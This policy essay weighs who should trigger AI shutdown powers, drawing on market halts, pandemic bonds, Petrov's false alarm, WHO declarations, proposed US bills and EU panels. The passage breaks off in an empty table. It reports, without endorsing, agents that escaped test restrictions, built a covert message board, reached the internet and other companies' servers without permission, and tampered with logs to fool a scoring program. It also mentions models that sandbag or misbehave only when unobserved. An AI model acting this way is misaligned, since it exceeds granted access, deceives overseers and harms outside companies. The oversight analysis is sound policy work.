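China introduced market-wide trading halts on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. The index fell past both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening.

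Its spokesman blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell as the index approached a threshold because they feared being unable to sell during a halt, and their selling pushed the index over it. The thresholds were also close together. When trading resumed after the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market. American exchanges leave six percentage points between their first two thresholds, and none of the four declines that triggered halts in March 2020 reached the second.

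In AI, too, people who know the threshold will react to it. A developer whose model is close to a shutdown score could stop testing just below it or choose an easier version of the test. A secret threshold would prevent some of this, but companies could not plan for it, and outsiders could not check whether officials had applied it honestly.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a harm indicator can miss an emergency. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of these bonds and arranged another $105 million of similar cover. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some of their money and poor countries would receive it. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 of them in a second country.

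Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing because only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. The same scheme sent Congo about $60 million from a separate cash fund, which gave officials more discretion.

The bonds paid out for Covid-19, but late. Among other conditions, twelve weeks had to have passed since the start of the outbreak, and cases had to be still growing. The firm that did the calculations confirmed on 17 April 2020 that the outbreak had met the conditions, five weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. By then more than 130,000 people had died. The bonds paid about $196 million, divided among 64 countries.

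The bonds had several conditions, each with a purpose. The requirement for deaths in a second country separated international epidemics from local ones, and investors needed precise terms to price the risk. But every added condition that makes false alarms rarer also makes misses more likely.

### Why most alarms may be false

Just after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov later described his decision as a fifty-fifty guess.

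His suspicion had a sound statistical basis, because when emergencies are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a regulator monitors about 190 AI systems every week, or roughly 10,000 system-weeks a year, and one of those system-weeks contains a real emergency. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary system-weeks.

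| | Weeks in a year | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 1 | 0.99 |
| No emergency | 9,999 | 10.00 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10.99 |

Only 0.99 of the 10.99 expected alarms, or 9%, are real. If a real emergency happened once in ten years instead of once a year, the share would fall to about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real at the original rate, the detector could give a false alarm in only about one ordinary week in 10,000, a tenth of the assumed rate.

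Whether a 9% chance of an emergency justifies a shutdown depends on how the loss from an emergency compares with the harm from a needless shutdown. In the earlier example, these were 100 and 25, so a neutral official would act only if the chance of an emergency were above 20%. Automatically shutting down at every alarm would prevent an expected loss of 99 a year and cause harm of 250. If each alarm instead led to a six-hour suspension with a harm of 5, the annual harm would be 50, and the rule would prevent more harm than it caused, provided that six hours were enough to prevent the loss. Someone who puts the loss from an emergency at 1,000 would accept even the full shutdowns.

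A second test is much more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it confirms 95% of real emergencies and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, a confirmation would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to about 65%. The ground radar in Petrov's case provided this kind of check, because clouds that caused a false satellite warning would not also cause a false radar reading. A second AI monitor trained on the same data as the first would help much less.

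### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In June 2026, people at OpenAI discounted a real alarm, which counts against the argument, often drawn from Petrov's story, for keeping a human between the alarm and the response. The AI agents that later broke into Hugging Face had been getting around their restrictions for weeks. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had turned an internal file server into a message board where they shared what they found.

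On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had already seen the message board in late May, along with agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the board was. They had the file server rebuilt, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

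OpenAI's timeline makes it possible to compare several indicators that a law might have used.

| Possible indicator | Date first met (2026) | Relative to the breach on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 46 days before |
| Agents gain administrator access to an internal server | 26 June | 15 days before |
| A security tool raises an alert | 27 June | 14 days before |
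| Agents run code on another company's servers (Modal, a cloud platform) | 9 July | 2 days before |
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Not met | – |

The earliest indicator in the table would have given more than six weeks' warning, but nobody knows how often it would also have gone off in tests where nothing serious followed. Agents often probe their surroundings, and an indicator chosen after an incident always looks better than it would have beforehand.

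The same caution applies to one of OpenAI's own findings. The company uses AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring it ran afterwards, and it does not report a false-alarm rate.

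### The incident under H.R. 9917

H.R. 9917 has no truly automatic indicator, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must still determine that a covered incident has occurred. But its list of incidents limits which events the Secretary may find to be covered, and the July breach is a good test of that list.

Two of the four incidents do not fit OpenAI's account. It does not describe agents resisting an instruction to shut down, and it does not report any deaths or losses near $100 million. Axios reports that the agents did run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories.

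The type of incident that covers concealment from a monitoring mechanism might fit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored the test, though it is debatable whether a scoring program is a "monitoring mechanism". Loss of control fits best, since OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack another company.

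However, all four incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. The agents were still working on ExploitGym tasks when they attacked, so in that sense the whole episode took place during a test.

The sponsors evidently disagree. Their announcement on 23 July cited the breach as an example of the risks the bill addresses (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). In August, Representative Lieu told CNBC that unauthorised hacks of other companies were a reason to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging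 Face disclosed the intrusion. The drafters cannot have had this case in mind when they wrote the exclusion, so the sponsors' later statements are weak evidence of what it means.

The better reading is that the attack fell outside the test. An exclusion for testing lets developers provoke bad behaviour safely without risking a shutdown order, and that purpose does not cover damage at a company that never agreed to take part. But the wording leaves some doubt, and a Secretary who did not want to act could cite that doubt as a reason.

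Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a second obstacle: the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack. This obstacle looks weaker because the text before the U.S. Congress defines a covered technology only by its computing cost. The third-party condition is part of the definition of a covered company, so OpenAI could qualify through the models it sells and then be answerable for an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the intrusion.

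Lieu's cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, has drafted better wording in a separate bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It excludes behaviour only if the sole cause was an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in public use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in public use. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on the test's own targets, not on Hugging Face. The bill also covers near misses that only luck or an outsider kept from becoming serious, which is roughly how the July incident ended.

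Even if H.R. 9917 had applied, the report it requires would probably have come too late to help Hugging Face. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the agents first broke in.

### Who supplies the readings

Developers hold most of the data that an AI indicator would need, including test results, internal logs and records of what a model wrote while working. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt co-wrote, was possible only because OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. OpenAI could redact the report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

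A developer can also change a reading without falsifying anything. After the breach, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both results are accurate for the conditions tested. A law that sets a threshold for dangerous behaviour must therefore also specify the test conditions, because otherwise the developer will choose them.

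The model can also interfere. Advanced models can often recognise when they are being tested, and some have deliberately scored below their ability. Perez compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, but points out that the cars had no part in devising the scheme. An AI system may behave differently under test without being told to. If the agents in July had fooled the scoring program, a regulator relying on ExploitGym scores would have received a result the agents had manipulated.

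Penalising bad readings can make an indicator less reliable. The Canary Institute's commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says that a developer whose models keep escaping from tests can train them either not to want to escape or to try only when nobody is watching, and reports of escapes would fall in both cases. The commentary considers today's models relatively easy to catch but does not expect that to last, which suggests that behavioural indicators will become less reliable as models improve.

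### Starting the power or starting a decision

An indicator can require someone to look at the evidence without switching anything off. Under Moran's bill, for example, a developer that learns of a reportable capability or behaviour has seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which must inform congressional leaders within 48 hours if the danger is imminent or continuing. Officials may use the report to respond to the risk but not to bring an enforcement case against the developer, which gives companies less reason to avoid looking for such problems.

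The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan on the same day as H.R. 9917, combines reporting with a power to suspend models. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including a loss of control that has harmed nobody. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The Secretary could therefore act before the harm occurred, but would again be relying on a forecast.

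*Congress moves at tech pace* identifies a gap between the two parts of the bill. Outside organisations that assess roughly the five largest companies must refer such a danger to the government within 72 hours. But incident reports from all other developers go to an under secretary who has no duty to pass them on, and the Secretary has no duty to act on any of them. A reporting rule like this supplies evidence, but an emergency can still be missed, as the example of OpenAI's staff, who had evidence on 27 June, shows.

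An automatic stop prevents that kind of miss but cannot recognise an unusual case. It works best when the stop is short and does little harm, the measurement comes from someone with no stake in it, and everyone knows when normal service will resume. Market halts largely meet these conditions, but an indefinite shutdown of an AI model that hospitals and banks rely on does not. Such a shutdown would also give a hostile group a reason to set off the trigger deliberately.

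OpenAI has since adopted a rule that falls between the two. Its systems now page researchers and security staff when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are still unsure are therefore expected to pause, whereas on 27 June uncertainty was a reason to carry on. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would eliminate the wait of up to 30 minutes but leave no one to check for a false alarm first.

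A government could adapt the same idea. An alarm would suspend a system for a short period, such as 24 hours, and the suspension would lapse unless an official confirmed in writing that the emergency was real. The base-rate example suggests why this might work, since a 9% chance was enough to justify a brief suspension but not a long shutdown. The official could no longer ignore a warning, and she would have to give reasons for any suspension longer than a day. But if the official who confirms the alarm also holds the power to extend the shutdown, she would still be judging her own trigger.

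## Certification by an independent body

A law could let one body confirm an alarm and another extend the shutdown, so that whoever declares the emergency does not gain the power that follows. Independent certification would then remove the private gain from declaring (b) but not the private cost (k), which can also be large for the certifiers.

### The Roman dictatorship

In the Roman Republic, two consuls normally led the government, and each could veto the other. When a crisis was too urgent for that arrangement, a dictator took supreme command, and no other magistrate could block him. The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino treat the office as a model of how to contain emergency power in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). The Senate decided that there was an emergency, and a consul then named someone other than himself as dictator, so the dictator had no say in whether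 Rome needed one. He served for at most six months and was supposed to restore the existing constitution without changing it.

The consuls also lost by the appointment, since the dictator outranked them, so they had little reason to invent a crisis.

Historians have found that the limits on the dictator were looser than this account suggests. Van den Berge reports in *Roman Dictatorship* that six of the 94 recorded dictators served well over six months, and that the ancient sources mention no controversy about it. Lazar's *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) lists seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. Van den Berge concludes that a shared moral and religious duty of good faith probably restrained dictators more than formal rules did.

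These corrections concern what dictators did in office. The separation between appointing and serving held for longer, and the sources report no abuse before the first century BC. Sulla had himself appointed in 82 BC, to end a civil war, and Caesar had himself appointed four times, finally "for all time". Both had armies loyal to them. Legally separating the certifier from the holder provides no check if the certifier cannot safely refuse.

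### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a modern procedure with a well-documented record. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The procedure has five steps:

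1. A government that detects an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it and, if it might qualify, another 24 hours to notify WHO. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources.
2. The Director-General consults the affected country and convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, whom he chooses from a standing roster.
3. The committee hears from the affected country and advises whether there is an emergency and what governments should do.
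4. The Director-General makes the determination. He must consider the committee's advice, along with the scientific evidence and the risk of international spread, but he can disagree with it.
5. He issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. These lapse after three months unless he renews them, and no government has to follow them.

The Director-General picks his advisers, can overrule them and then issues the recommendations himself, so his power is formally close to a self-judging trigger. But he gains very little by declaring an emergency, because governments can close borders and confine people under their own laws whether or not he declares one.

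### Ebola, Covid-19 and mpox

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, convened the emergency committee in August and declared an emergency on the 8th, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. A review panel that WHO had commissioned called the delay unjustifiable.

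The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus in China and split almost evenly on whether it was an emergency. Members could only advise for or against a declaration, and they asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, did not declare an emergency until 30 January, when the committee met again and agreed that he should. By then confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to about 7,800. Governments have since added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but no lower one.

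The Director-General can declare an emergency without the committee's backing, and this first happened with mpox. In July 2022 nine committee members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, with more than 16,000 cases reported from 75 countries. Cases began to fall within weeks, and he ended the emergency the following May. The small number of deaths could mean that the declaration was unnecessary or that the response that followed it worked.

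If WHO's emergency committee had held the power to declare an emergency over mpox in 2022, it would not have done so. Giving the final decision to the director-general avoided deadlock, but it made the experts' independence matter less. Having a single decider also did not prevent months of delay over Ebola in 2014. Margaret Chan, then director-general, had almost nothing to gain by declaring an emergency, and she risked offending the member states that WHO depends on for money and cooperation.

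### A certifier with few powers

Tedros could not enforce his recommendations. In early 2020 he advised against restricting travel to and from China, and dozens of governments restricted it anyway. The regulations require governments to give reasons for measures that go further than WHO recommends, but many never did. Other governments did very little for weeks after the declaration.

WHO's weak powers help protect its independence. Critics can accuse a Director-General of misjudging an outbreak or giving in to a powerful country, but hardly of inventing an outbreak to rule by decree. The obvious way to make a certifier more effective is to give it powers of its own, but that would restore the incentive that certification is meant to remove, because the certifier would gain power by declaring an emergency.

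A statute can avoid part of this problem by letting the holder of an override power use it only after a separate certifier has found that an emergency exists. This guards against false alarms. But a holder who would rather do nothing can ignore the finding, so the law also needs to require the holder to respond.

An independent body can only publish its findings if they don't trigger anyone's override powers. On 21 September 2026, 72 days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, released its assessment. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that stopping this incident does not show that humans can reliably control AI agents. The panel considers control lost when people can no longer depend on being able to steer, restrain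 or halt an autonomous system. This definition is much narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, and a certifier could apply it more consistently. The panel's findings had no legal consequence because no law provides for one.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has gone further by connecting its experts to an authority that can act. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people under the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and can send it a *qualified alert* under Article 90.

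To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a particular model creates a specific danger at EU level, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. It may also issue one when a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which bring extra duties for the developer. An alert needs a majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, and must set out the facts and reasons. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which is appropriate because the panel has no power to shut anything down.

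After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the developer, test the model, and ask for measures up to restricting or recalling it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to use any of these powers. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information, but not when it decides to do nothing and closes an alert.

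The Commission can use its powers without an alert, so the panel does not protect against a false alarm by the Commission. It helps prevent missed dangers, because an official who would rather ignore one must at least open and close a file, and 31 experts will know that she closed it.

The panel is more independent of AI companies than of the Commission. Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they publish declarations of interest. But the Commission chooses the members and the chair, can renew their two-year terms, and helps run the secretariat. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid. To obtain company documents, the panel's rapporteur needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can still refuse the request.

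The panel has probably not issued an alert yet. It held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) later described such incidents as the first test of enforcement. After the meeting, the panel contributed to questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes these questions but mentions no alert. The regulation does not expressly require the secretariat to publish alerts, so the panel could have issued one without announcing it.

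*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which some campaigners urge the European Council to ensure that the Commission follows its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, since the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

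Anthropic proposed a stronger form of certification on 10 June, two days before the order against its own models. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) suggested that large developers regularly engage at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

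One of the framework's options would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. It could pursue a remedy only for one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

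The fourth violation relies almost purely on independent certification, at least when the finding comes from the evaluator. Under this option, Lutnick could not have acted on his department's "evaluation of the risks" alone. Amazon's report would not have been enough either, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and therefore not a disinterested evaluator of its models.

The second and third violations restore some of the discretion that the option removes. An agency that wanted to block a model could argue that the evaluator who cleared it was unqualified or had too little time. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to seek any remedy in court, which would limit this discretion. For imminent risks, it would allow provisional measures that expire after a set period unless a court upholds them.

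Speed is a greater difficulty. Developers would publish their main risk reports every six months, but the June dispute went from a phone call to a shutdown in about a day. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed assessing each company's most capable models every quarter. She argued that checks just before a release come under pressure to finish quickly. Regular assessment would also help in an emergency, because an evaluator who already knows a model could judge a newly reported bypass in hours.

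Anthropic would have benefited from a rule against the government acting on its own assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine the details closely, but the same rule would protect any other developer that had quarrelled with an administration.

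### When companies judge their own thresholds

No American law yet requires such a system, so developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release. The trigger is self-judging, although a company restricting its own product is not using an override power. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a "voluntary framework". Under it, the company identifies the risks, evaluates its models and decides what to do. It says it will keep updating the policy.

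In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the finding on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

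In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

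Outsiders have more reason to believe OpenAI's finding than Anthropic's, even if both companies tested equally well. A developer loses money by announcing that its model has failed, so it is unlikely to do so without evidence. A finding that a model is safe enough brings in revenue, and a careless developer would announce that finding too. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a self-judging company can stop a release. But OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach and had unusually strong reasons to avoid another incident. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

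Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that in sport "you have to separate the referee from the team players", and concluded that government should have authority over the companies. His principle also applies to the government when it gains power from the decision.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. These *embedded evaluators* have long-term access, similar to an employee's, to models, staff and internal documents that an ordinary tester would not see. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

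Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
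| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Legal power to compel | None | None |

METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger when nobody can predict what an investigation will need to examine, because an agreed scope may exclude the problem. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving several organisations, which can notice different things and disagree in public. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish than METR. In an emergency, OpenAI's right to request a delay could matter more than its right to redact, because a complete report published a month later can't help someone decide whether to stop a model today.

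Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Both work on site, but bank examiners work for an authority that can demand records and penalise the bank, and the bank cannot end their access. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. Perez therefore argues that the law should give independent evaluators and public authorities enforceable access to the evidence that a decision to stop would be based on.

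In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the AI Office asks how long a developer should be able to delay a report, on what grounds it may redact one, and whether a report should state if the missing material affects the conclusions. Such a statement would help readers a great deal while revealing little of what the developer wants to keep secret.

### Five tests of independence

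A certifier's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it, how it gets its evidence, whether it can publish its findings, and whether anyone has to respond to them. The table applies these tests to three of the bodies above.

| Test | WHO Director-General | EU scientific panel | Evaluator in Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Member states elect him | The Commission | The developer, or random assignment in high-stakes cases |
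| Money | Member states and donors | The Commission | Possibly the government or a common industry fund |
| Access to evidence | Governments must report outbreaks, but WHO cannot force its way in | Through the AI Office, which may refuse | Unredacted reports, the most capable models and answers to questions |
| Right to publish | Yes | Opinions, except for confidential material | Yes, except for confidential material |
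| Duty to answer | Governments must explain stricter measures | The AI Office must decide within two weeks | None: the agency may act but need not |

The best evidence on what keeps a certifier independent concerns who appoints and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes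 together, so the result does not show the effect of random assignment alone.

Anthropic's framework recommends such measures against "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most lenient reviewer. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

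An emergency certifier needs to be independent of the government department that uses the override power, as well as of the developer. CAISI, the testing centre to which Kessler referred Congress after the June order, belongs to the department that issued the order. It may test models very well, but as a certifier for that department it would fail the test of appointment. Britain's AI Security Institute has a different weakness. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had been working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release. Because the government has to negotiate this access, the other side can withdraw it.

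### Capture, scarce expertise and one-sided blame

A certifier can pass every formal test of independence and still adopt the views of the people around it. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that they had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who spend a long time inside a company get better evidence, but they are also more likely to become deferential. The AI Office suggests rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Both would reduce the risk, but rotation also replaces evaluators who know the systems with ones who have to learn them.

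The small number of qualified people makes rotation harder. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission's list of panel members includes METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach; Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research; and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. They serve on these bodies because they understand the subject, and the overlap is not evidence of bias. But if three bodies share members, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups. An expert whose organisation needs a developer's permission to work may also hesitate to vote for an alert about that developer. Excluding everyone with such connections would leave the panel with fewer people who have seen the systems from inside.

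The third problem is that a certifier can be blamed for her mistakes. Suppose she suffers a personal penalty f for a false alarm and m for a miss. She will declare an emergency when p exceeds (C + f)/(L + m + C + f). The table uses L = 100 and C = 25, as in the earlier example.

| Blame | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Only for false alarms (f = 25) | 0.33 |
| Only for misses (m = 100) | 0.11 |
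| For both, in proportion to the harm (f = 25, m = 100) | 0.20 |

Blame therefore doesn't distort the decision if it is proportionate to the harm each mistake causes, but it rarely is. After Chan declared a flu pandemic in 2009 that turned out milder than many had feared, European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. This may partly explain her caution over Ebola five years later. Drug regulators face the opposite pressure, because the public can more easily identify patients harmed by an approved drug than patients who died waiting for approval.

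An AI certifier could face pressure to be too lenient or too strict. In ordinary times it is more likely to miss dangers, because a developer whose model is offline will complain at once and can afford good lawyers, while an overlooked danger stays invisible until something goes wrong. After a disaster, the same certifier might approve almost nothing. Requiring it to publish its risk estimate with every decision, including decisions not to declare an emergency, would partly address this. Someone would still have to judge the certifier, as Kelsen's critics said of his court, but they would have a record of its estimates to examine. That record should also cover near misses, since real emergencies may be too rare to reveal a pattern.

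## Dual-key triggers: requiring two bodies to agree

When a certifier decides alone, her finding takes effect even if she is wrong. A dual-key trigger requires a second body to agree. This makes false alarms rarer but missed emergencies more common, because either body can now prevent action. The size of both effects depends on how often the two bodies make the same mistake.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

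The best-known rule of this kind protects American nuclear weapons from the people who handle them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step. In missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

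Crews may depart from the safety rules in an emergency, but they may not fire a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. That order comes from the president, whom the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons. Neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. He might have persuaded a president not to launch, but he could not have stopped a launch by refusing.

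The usual justification for a single decider is that there may be little time. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Critics reply that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president considering using nuclear weapons first would often have time to consult Congress. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger reason for a single decider when an attack is already under way than when it is not.

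### Consent, ratification and veto

Constitutions give a second body a say over emergencies in three main ways, which differ in what happens if that body does nothing. If the law requires its consent beforehand, the state of emergency never starts. If the law requires ratification, the holder of the power can act at once, but the measure lapses unless the second body approves it by a deadline. If the second body can only veto the measure afterwards, the measure continues until that body votes to end it.

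A veto is the weakest of the three, because a parliament that cannot meet or cannot agree leaves the emergency in force. A veto can still work quickly, as when South Korea's parliament voted down martial law within hours in December 2024. Some countries combine the methods. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days on the cabinet's advice. The Sejm, the lower house, can annul it during that time, and the president needs its consent for a single 60-day extension.

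A duty to consult does not give the people consulted a veto. A French president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council before taking emergency powers, but none of them can stop him. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, likewise lets the Homeland Security Secretary act against the advice of the two officials she must consult. An order that requires a countersignature is invalid without one, but in Weimar the president could dismiss a chancellor who refused to sign.

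Suppose a president wrongly finds an emergency in 10% of the cases where there is none, and a chancellor who fears dismissal signs every declaration. Requiring both signatures still produces a false alarm in 10% of those cases. A second signature reduces false alarms only if the person giving it sometimes refuses and the refusal blocks the declaration.

### The arithmetic of joint errors

Suppose each of two bodies has probability α of finding an emergency when there is none and probability β of missing a real one, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree before acting, they act on a false alarm with probability α². Both recognise a real emergency with probability (1 − β)², so the pair fails to act on it with probability 1 − (1 − β)².

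The table uses α = 10% and β = 20%. Its last column applies the rules to 100 alarms, of which 9 are real, the same share as in the earlier example of an AI detector. It counts 100 units of harm for each missed emergency and 25 for each needless shutdown.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Harm per 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
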